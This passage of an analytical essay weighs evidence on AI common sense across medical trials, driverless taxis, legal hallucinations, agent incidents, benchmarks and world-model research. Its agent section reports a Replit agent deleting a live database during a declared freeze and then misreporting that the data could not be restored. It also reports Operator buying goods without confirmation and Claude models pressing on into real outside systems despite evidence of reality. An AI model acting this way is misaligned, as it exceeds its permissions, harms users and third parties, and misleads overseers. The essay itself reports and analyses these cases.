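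A bad outcome is also weak evidence about a model's common sense until one knows what information the model had. If a hospital's records give the wrong weight for a patient, a model with perfect common sense will still calculate the wrong dose. To blame poor common sense or a misreading of what the user wanted, one has to show that the model had the information it needed and still chose badly.

### When patients ask a chatbot

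In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then listed the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

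Given the full scenarios, the models identified at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

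The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, some 26 percentage points less often than when they read the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least another 34 points less often, so more than half of the total drop came after the chatbot had already mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants did little to filter out the wrong ones, since 38.7% of the conditions they finally listed were correct.

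In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, people also left some necessary information out of their first message. Doctors expect this and ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final one in 66 cases. Most medical tests of models skip the interview by giving the model a case that somebody has already organized.

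Some errors clearly came from the models. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Anyone with common sense would know that both can't be right for the same caller. The trial doesn't show how much of the overall loss came from errors like these, because the researchers coded only a small sample of conversations in detail.

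*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that pre-training teaches a model to extend the text in front of it but not to notice what is missing, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned. That could explain why a chatbot fails to ask about a stiff neck. Post-training that rewards answers more than questions could also explain it, and the training experiments with clarifying questions suggest that this matters a good deal. Bean and colleagues didn't compare models trained in different ways, so their trial can't separate the two explanations.

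Their trial casts doubt on tests that don't involve real users. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it answered correctly. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on a given scenario did not predict how real people did on it. Many tests of whether agents ask good questions also rely on simulated users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of a test can also make consumer health chatbots look worse than they are.

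The three models are now old, and the participants weren't ill or frightened. Newer models may generate better questions, but finding out whether their users make better decisions would require another trial with real people.

### Trials in which AI help improved care

The best evidence on the other side comes from a randomized trial at two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot alone, use it with staff help, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis covers 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The chatbot, built on a small OpenAI model, interviewed each patient for about three and a half minutes and wrote a referral report, which the specialist read in 15 seconds on average.

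Consultations took 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients in the chatbot group rated communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 in the other group. Specialists rated the value of the report for coordinating care at 3.69 for the chatbot group and 1.73 for the other group. Help from staff made no significant difference to these results.

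The last comparison favors the chatbot because the control group's reports listed only each patient's age and sex. A paper questionnaire might have achieved some of the same gain. Patients who used the chatbot also spent more time describing their problem, about 6.7 minutes in total including its interview. The main outcomes were time and ratings, so the trial shows a better process but not that patients recovered faster or more often.

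Even so, how people arranged the work around the model probably accounts for much of the difference between the Chinese and British results. Both studies used OpenAI models of about the same generation. In China, developers had worked with patients and doctors to design a chatbot specifically for taking medical histories, and a specialist read the result. In Britain, people used a general chatbot and had to decide what to mention and judge its suggestions themselves.

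AI help reduced errors in one cardiology study. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each case, one cardiologist wrote an assessment alone and another wrote one with help from AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were aided found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unaided assessments and 13.1% of the aided ones, and missing content in 37.4% of the unaided and 17.8% of the aided.

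In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists also reported a hallucination by AMIE that was probably clinically significant. For example, AMIE reported a heart muscle abnormality that wasn't in the scan results, and withdrew it when a cardiologist questioned it. Another error came mainly from missing data. AMIE concluded that one of two measurements of a patient's heart function had to be wrong, but the patient had been treated between the two tests. Nobody had given AMIE the dates, though a careful doctor might have asked for them.

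The largest of these trials, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of these officers to work with or without an AI system that commented on their electronic notes.

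Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't establish a benefit or rule out a modest one. Clinicians in the AI group did write better notes, and experts were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

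This may be partly because clinicians often didn't take good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious alert and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A model with a better grasp of medicine would have done little for those patients. But a 4.2% rate of doubtful advice would be far too high for a system that prescribed drugs by itself.

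In a study with no comparison group, Google's AMIE took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while doctors watched every chat. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a chat for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six chats. With no stops in 98 chats, the rate of such stops for similar patients is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Google announced the results in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), but only a trial in which some patients don't use AMIE could test whether those relationships improve.

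### What driverless fleets have achieved

Driverless taxis are the strongest evidence that a system containing learned predictors can meet a demanding safety standard. Waymo's published safety data cover 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Waymo estimates that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, and 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

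These journeys were not randomly assigned, so the result depends on how well the human benchmark matches them. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, described the method in a 2025 study of the first 56.7 million miles. They took human crash rates from police records and adjusted them for the kinds of street where Waymo drives and for minor injuries that are never reported to the police. They counted every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it, which works against the company. Crashes with serious injuries were 85% less frequent, but there were so few that the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also analyzed insurance claims and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

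Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Traffic in the United States kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Counting such deaths raises the number of miles needed, and excluding them requires someone to judge who was at fault.

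These figures describe a whole system, of which the learned predictor is only one part. Waymo's cars measure distances with lasers and radar as well as cameras. They carry detailed maps of lanes, kerbs and signs, and they drive only in areas the company has prepared. Software checks each planned path, and when a situation is unclear, the car can stop or request advice from remote staff. The record is good evidence that a system built on learned prediction can be safe enough for high-stakes use. It is also consistent with Worden's view that every network should have an outer layer of checkable software. It doesn't show how safely the predictor would drive without the other parts of the system.

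The remaining failures often occur in situations that a human driver would find simple. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo recalled its software that December. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sent remote staff so many confirmation requests at once that replies were slow and cars blocked the streets. A fault in shared software or a shared support desk affects a whole fleet, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time.

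The clearest failure to represent the world came from Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its taxi service. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a side impact, but the software's record of the scene no longer included the person under the car. An explicit world model, such as Marcus recommends, can therefore also lead to harm when it is wrong or incomplete.

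A car passing a stopped school bus is harder to interpret. The model may have missed the sign, misjudged whether the rule applied, or predicted that the bus would remain stopped without accounting for children who might be crossing. Outsiders without the car's internal records can assume that it lacked common sense, but they can't confirm it.

### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps the best-known record of AI failures in law. It lists court decisions about hallucinated material, mostly citations of cases that don't exist, but doesn't give a failure rate. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 in November 2026. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use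 was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that never led to a decision.

The count can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin logged 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026. If people had used AI for 50,000 filings that quarter, those cases would be 0.75% of the total, or 0.0075% if they had used it for five million. Better detection can also raise the count even if the models improve. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

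The number of new cases has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but some of the fall may reflect cases not yet added to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in the database at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases now date from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) warned that its sample of US cases from the database was out of date almost immediately.

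Local lists have the same limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached its hundredth case in October, but that count includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

Laboratory tests can measure how often a tool hallucinates because the total number of answers is known. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, even though they searched legal databases first. These rates apply to the questions the researchers chose and the tools of that period. The rate in legal filings should be lower where lawyers check their citations.

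The court records show more clearly who failed at each step. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the other side asked about them, the lawyers stood by the cases and handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, more for failing to check the cases and then misleading the court than for the original error.

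The model invented the cases, which is the kind of failure the hallucination bound would lead one to expect from pre-training, but the lawyers were responsible for filing them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer who had revised a brief with AI learned from the other side that it contained fabricated quotations. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He had already been told about the errors by then, so no improvement in the model could have helped.

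Professional training doesn't prevent such lapses. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent, which reportedly came from an AI answer to an internet search. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who cited fictitious or inaccurate cases in three filings. A federal judge barred him from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

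A model that invents a case has failed to give the lawyer what they want, but it may still have represented the request correctly. It may be unable to tell a real citation from a plausible one, or it may have learned that guessing scores better than expressing uncertainty. The records contain only the output, so they can't establish whether the model misunderstood the lawyer's intent. They do show that trained readers trusted fluent text enough to skip a check that would have taken minutes.

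### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Incidents with AI agents are better documented because the software logs each step. But their rate is also unknown, because companies don't publish how many sessions end without trouble.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people program by giving instructions in English. He had declared a freeze and told the agent repeatedly not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored.

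Lemkin had stated his wishes in full, so the agent did not need to infer them, but it failed to act on a condition he had set. The model later generated text attributing the deletion to panic, but that text is not evidence of the actual cause. The procedure was also at fault, because Replit had given an experimental agent the power to erase live data. Replit later began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. With that separation in place, the same mistake would have destroyed only a copy.

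A smaller incident is more relevant to user intent. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen from a grocery service with his stored credit card, for $31.43 including delivery and other charges. Fowler had asked it to find eggs, not to buy them, and few people looking for cheap eggs would want to pay that much. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before a purchase, and the company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

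Here the model had everything it needed, and a sensible assistant would have reported a price. The case therefore shows that the model failed to understand the user's intent, or at least to act on it. But it is only one purchase by an early version of one product. Tests with hundreds of controlled tasks, such as those on vague requests to delete files or branches, are better evidence that the problem is common.

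The 2026 cybersecurity incidents are more serious and harder to classify. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models came across evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on with the task. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, and found no attempt to conceal it.

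People made the first errors by leaving the connection open and giving the models a false description of their situation. A human tester with the same briefing might also have explained away an early clue, but a careful one would have stopped to ask as the clues accumulated, because strangers would bear the consequences of a mistake. The incidents therefore show poor judgment about when a stated assumption no longer holds, rather than an inability to represent the real situation, since a model can only discount evidence it has in some sense registered. The agents in AgentAbstain behaved similarly, often continuing after a tool had returned evidence of a problem.

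### Military use and the strike on Minab

For military decisions, the public evidence is much thinner, and the main objections are based on how the models work. In *A Grounded Introduction to Large Language Model and Generative AI Technology*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government on security, Shapiro and Alspector (2024) call generative AI extremely powerful but also an impaired model of cognition. They argue that statistical prediction gives a system no built-in ability to separate fact from fiction, respect cause and effect, plan, follow social norms or exercise judgment. They expect these weaknesses to persist because the remedies are partial, specific to one task and external to the predictor.

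They conclude that generative AI needs further advances, and risks performing poorly, in three kinds of high-value work: intelligence analysis, critical thinking that draws on several sources, and high-risk decisions that demand judgment. They recommend using it in partnership with people for this work.

The argument infers what a trained system can't do from what training rewards, a weak step it shares with other arguments from principle. Parts of it are also out of date, because training on checkable rewards has made models much better at inference and planning than the GPT-4 generation that Shapiro and Alspector describe. Their doubts about judgment have held up better, since the prospect of irreversible damage did little to restrain agents in later tests. Their point that remedies lie outside the predictor also fits the driverless taxis, although the external parts of those systems work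 well enough to produce a very good record.

Having people work with a model is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Clinicians in Kenya often rejected a model's good advice, and lawyers accepted court cases that models had invented. A commander reviewing a machine's list of targets could make either mistake.

The deadliest event in this debate is a strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In the war's first 24 hours, the Maven system, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US military, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook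 India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

It is unclear whether a language model contributed to the strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

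The competing explanations place the failure in different parts of the process. If the intelligence file described the site as it had been years earlier, the data were wrong before any model processed them. If somebody had warned that the building was a school and officers went ahead, the failure lay with people and command. If reviewers approved targets faster than they could check them, the failure lay in the procedure. The pace alone doesn't prove that they did. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours of work, which can be done in a day at 21 desks staffed around the clock.

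Claude would have shown a grave failure of common sense if it had received recent images of a playground, along with an old label that said "barracks", and had summarised the site as a barracks without mentioning the conflict. No published account shows that this happened, or that Claude handled the target at all. To find out, investigators would need the material that any model received about the site, what it returned, and what the officers who approved the strike saw on their screens.

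## Comparisons across model generations and designs

Developers have since replaced the chatbots in the British medical trial, the agent that bought the eggs and the version of ChatGPT that invented cases for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. Comparing old models with new ones shows which failures can be reduced, but rarely whether scale reduced them, because size, training data, reward training, chain of thought and tools usually all change at once. Keeping the model fixed and changing the task or the tools is more informative, as is training small models that differ in only one respect.

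### Common answers and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues used the training objective to predict where models would fail. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when a task is common in that text and when the right answer looks like ordinary text. They expected this to hold even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability ought not to matter.

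Shift ciphers are a good test of whether a model does better on a common task than on an equally hard but rarer one. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". A shift of 12 is no harder to decode but less than a hundredth as common on the internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

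| GPT-4's task | Easier case | Accuracy | Harder case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The answer is a likely sentence | 51% | The answer is an unlikely one | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer is a likely sentence | 97% | The answer is an unlikely one | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The most common variant | 42% | A rare variant | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | The input is a likely sentence | 21% | The input is an unlikely one | 11% |

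The wrong answers make sense as predictions. Suppose a model reads the coded letters imperfectly, so that the letters favour the true word over a similar one by only three to one. If the similar word is ten times as common in that context, a good predictor will prefer the similar word by ten to three. A model used in a hospital could make the same error with a rare drug whose name resembles a common one, although McCoy and colleagues didn't test anything like that.

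*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that ciphers suit this question because researchers can vary their difficulty and frequency separately. A cipher's difficulty depends on how many places each letter moves, while its frequency depends on people's habits. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions helped most with the rare shifts. The models may have struggled with these partly because they lacked a procedure for letters that run past the end of the alphabet, which the instructions supplied.

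Reasoning models write out such procedures without being told to. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The penalty for rare tasks almost disappeared. o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters. The penalty returned on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers and acronyms, o1 also wrote far more reasoning for the rare version, even when it was as accurate as on the common one.

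The preference for likely answers was more persistent. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 92% when the answer was most likely and 47% when it was least likely. Both scores are much better than GPT-4's 51% and 13%, but the gap between them grew from 38 to 45 percentage points. McCoy and colleagues suggest giving models components that don't rely on probability, such as a program that runs Python code.

### Rare programming languages and the value of tools

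A newer test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), applies the same idea to programming. It tests five models on 80 problems that any programming language can express, using Python, JavaScript and five languages that hardly anybody uses. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which operate on a memory tape, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles (2019) have a similar purpose, because they measure how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar abstract tasks.

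The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, the highest score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 when it could see what its program did and correct the program up to five times. All the problems that models solved in the rare languages were among the easiest quarter, such as adding two numbers. Showing the models three solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

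Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap largely to a lack of training data, but their figures fit this only loosely. GitHub has 86 public code repositories labelled Befunge-98 and 125 labelled Whitespace, yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. These languages are also awkward by design. Unlike the cipher tests, this test therefore does not separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

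A few months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave problems from the same benchmark to six agents that could edit files and run programs. The best agent outscored the worst by 88.4 percentage points, so it must have scored at least 88.4%. Earlier agents with access to interpreters had reached at most 13.8%, according to EsoLang-Bench's website.

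The strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs to generate code in the rare languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98 rather than writing it directly. They then tested and repaired those generators. When the researchers forbade this, performance fell sharply. GPT-5.4 had done badly in the earlier study at the same reasoning setting, so its improvement came from the tools and the extra chances to test its work, not from more parameters.

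The agents still had the weakness, but they worked around it by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Some models could not do this unaided. Written advice hardly helped the weaker agents. Ready-made Python helper code from Opus greatly improved two of them, but a third, Claude Haiku 4.5, still scored low. The method also works only for tasks that a program can translate exactly, which rules out most of what a nurse or a lawyer writes.

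### Proofs and freelance projects

AI results in mathematics have made older doubts about long chains of reasoning outdated. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow discusses the result and its Lean proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and proved the main result in Lean, as GeekRadar reported.

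A proof of this kind needs very many correct steps in a row. If LeCun's formula for accumulating error described these systems, they would almost never finish one. The results also refute the idea that models trained first on human text can only recombine what people have written, since nobody had written these proofs.

However, a finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. Over 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and a perfect checker would identify any that are valid. Without a checker, the user has 300 candidate proofs, about three of them valid, and no easy way to tell which. A conjecture also states its goal completely, whereas an agent asked to clean up "the old files" has to work out which files the user means.

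The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. By this standard, a client would still reject more than half of Fable 5.2's work, but the increase over 13 months shows that the 2.5% score was not a lasting limit.

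### Physics questions and physics research

Physics shows how much the kind of task matters, because two groups of researchers tested the same model on very different work.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six benchmarks of questions with a definite final answer. Many of the models' apparent errors came from faults in the tests. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key wrote the same quantity as √6·P/18. In the three benchmarks built from existing exercises, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent errors to the questions, the answer keys or the graders, and the other four to the model.

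After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CritPt, a set of advanced questions from experts, was 87.5%, compared with a published 32.3%. Its score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

The second gain is less convincing because, for that benchmark, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The corrected set kept 116 of 202 questions. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but nobody checked the questions the model had supposedly got right. The CritPt result is firmer because the physicists kept 54 of the 56 questions they reviewed. Even before they repaired any questions, the model scored 82.6% against the physicists' own answers.

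Research projects are much harder for the same model. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) contains 56 tasks built from projects that physicists had carried out themselves. An agent receives the kind of short brief a supervisor might give, then has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the calculations and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers are correct and its research meets every requirement that the task's author considers essential to its validity. The highest pass rate for any agent was 27.4% (46 of 168 runs). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly saturated CritPt, passed 7.1% of its runs.

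| Model | Correct numbers | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |

The newer Sol and Opus models are much better, and their improvement goes beyond getting the numbers right. Among runs with correct numbers, the share that also met the other requirements rose from 36% to 59% for Sol and from 47% to 60% for Opus. Gemini 4 Argon got about as many numbers right as GPT-6.1 Sol but passed less than half as often.

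You and colleagues also had people examine all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra. Insufficiently rigorous reasoning contributed to 48% of the failures, poor physical intuition to 34%, weak use of the literature to 27% and misread or ignored instructions to 26%. Gaps in physics knowledge were much less common. In a typical failure of rigour, the agent checked its result with a method that depended on the same wrong assumption, so the check always passed. In some cases of misread instructions, the author thought any specialist would have understood what the brief implied.

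Research tests can contain faults too. The examiners found that nine of Astra's runs had failed unfairly, and correcting those results raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%, a much smaller correction than the one to CritPt.

### How much cheap checking explains

Conclusive, inexpensive checks can help during both training and use. In training, developers can reward a model for every answer that a program verifies. In use, the system can discard failed attempts and try again.

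This fits much of the evidence. A mathematical agent can run the proof checker as often as needed. A model answering CritPt can't see the answers, but developers can train it on many other problems with known answers. A research agent in FrontierPhysics can't see the hidden tests, so it has to design its own checks, and Astra often made mistakes in doing so. Rewards for good research are also harder to automate.

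The Remote Labor Index fits this pattern less well, because its best score rose more than sixteenfold even though people judge the finished projects and no automatic check can do so reliably. Freelance work includes parts that software can verify, such as whether a program runs, and training on those parts may also improve performance on the rest. The share of numerically correct physics runs that met the study's other requirements also rose, which suggests that some harder-to-check abilities are improving.

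A research project also takes longer than a CritPt question, its goal is less fully specified, and an early mistake can spoil hours of work. To separate the effect of checking from these other differences, researchers could rerun the FrontierPhysics tasks and let agents consult the hidden numerical tests while they work. If the overall pass rate hardly changed, a lack of checking during the work would not be the main obstacle.

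### How JEPA predicts without reproducing the input

LeCun's alternative changes what a model predicts. Its name, JEPA, stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. Zhu distinguishes world models that predict future observations from those that predict how an internal representation will change, and JEPA belongs to the second group. The video version works like this:

1. Software hides part of a video, such as the end of a clip.
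2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible part into vectors.
3. A second encoder turns the hidden part into target vectors.
4. A predictor receives the vectors for the visible part and estimates the targets.
5. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the targets.

In symbols,

loss = ‖predictor(encoder(visible)) − target encoder(hidden)‖

When a cup falls off a table, JEPA can represent that the cup breaks and leave the unpredictable position of each piece out of its vectors. But both encoders could trivially reduce the loss to zero by returning the same vector for every video. The video models avoid this by making the second encoder a slowly moving average of the first instead of adjusting it directly to reduce the loss.

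For planning, the predictor also receives an action. The software predicts the vectors resulting from many possible sequences of actions and compares them with the vectors for a picture of the goal. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and repeats the search.

At the RAISE Summit, LeCun said that AMI Labs' V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). When a ball vanishes in mid-air, for example, the model's prediction error jumps. Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025 and reported training it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that the model could then plan movements for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, and that it picked up and placed new objects with 65% to 80% success. People still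 did clearly better than V-JEPA 2 on three new tests of physical understanding, according to Meta.

These results cover video and short arm movements, but not vague instructions, unstated conditions or rare dangers on a road. V-JEPA doesn't process written or spoken requests by itself, so a household robot would also need a language system, which could misunderstand "put these away". LeCun also wants to use world models in power plants and pharmaceutical manufacturing, where 80% success would be far too low.

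JEPA's loss has no term for importance either. It favours details that help predict the rest of the video, and these aren't always the ones that matter. A child's foot beneath a parked bus covers few pixels and may be hard to predict, but a driver needs to know about it.

Waymo's motion model predicts tokens, and its results in simulation improved with more computation, so LeCun goes too far when he says that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world". But the model predicts where road users will move, not what a camera will see, so it also leaves out most of the unpredictable detail. This supports LeCun's point about pixels.

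### Separating memory from prediction

Another proposal keeps the transformer and next-token training but changes how the network stores information. In an ordinary transformer, the vectors at each position are used both to predict the next token and to store whatever later positions will need. For example, after "the nurse gave the patient", the best next word may be "a", but the useful information to store is who gave something to whom.

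In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) separate predicting the next token from storing information for later use. They insert an extra position after every token and make the prediction there. The network keeps the vectors at the original positions for later use and discards those at the extra positions after a short distance. In their largest models, with 1.7 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 2.458 to 2.390 after 20 billion training tokens. An ordinary transformer needed about 2.6 times as many tokens to match that loss. Average accuracy on five standard tests rose from 63.2% to 66.3%.

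The separation accounts for only part of the reduction in loss. The researchers also trained a model that had the extra position but used the same vectors for both jobs. At the largest size, it achieved about 70% of the reduction. On other kinds of text it achieved only about 37% of the improvement, so the separation seems to matter more there. Each training step takes up to twice as long, but the network learns enough from each token to more than make up for the extra time in the end.

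"State" here means information that the network stores for later tokens, which may not accurately describe a ward or a street. Monea and colleagues didn't test whether their network handles detours better than the taxi models did, or whether it correctly updates what it stores about a patient's allergy. The design is promising because it might help with both, and testing it on the Manhattan routes would take little effort.

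### Language models as simulators

A language model can also serve as the world model in a planner. Zhu points out that next-token training on text teaches a model about actions in several ways. For example, the model has to predict a consequence from an action in "she left the milk out overnight, so it went sour", and an action from a consequence in "the milk went sour because she". A planner can use this knowledge by having the model predict the results of several possible actions, repeating this from each predicted result, and choosing the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome.

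This only works if the model's answers to "what if" questions are reliable. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested current models on open questions that require following the consequences of a change over a long period. Even the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect. The models did better on science and technology, where consequences often follow stable mechanisms. A planner may also make the errors worse, because it searches for the sequence with the best predicted outcome and so tends to pick sequences whose outcomes the model overestimates.

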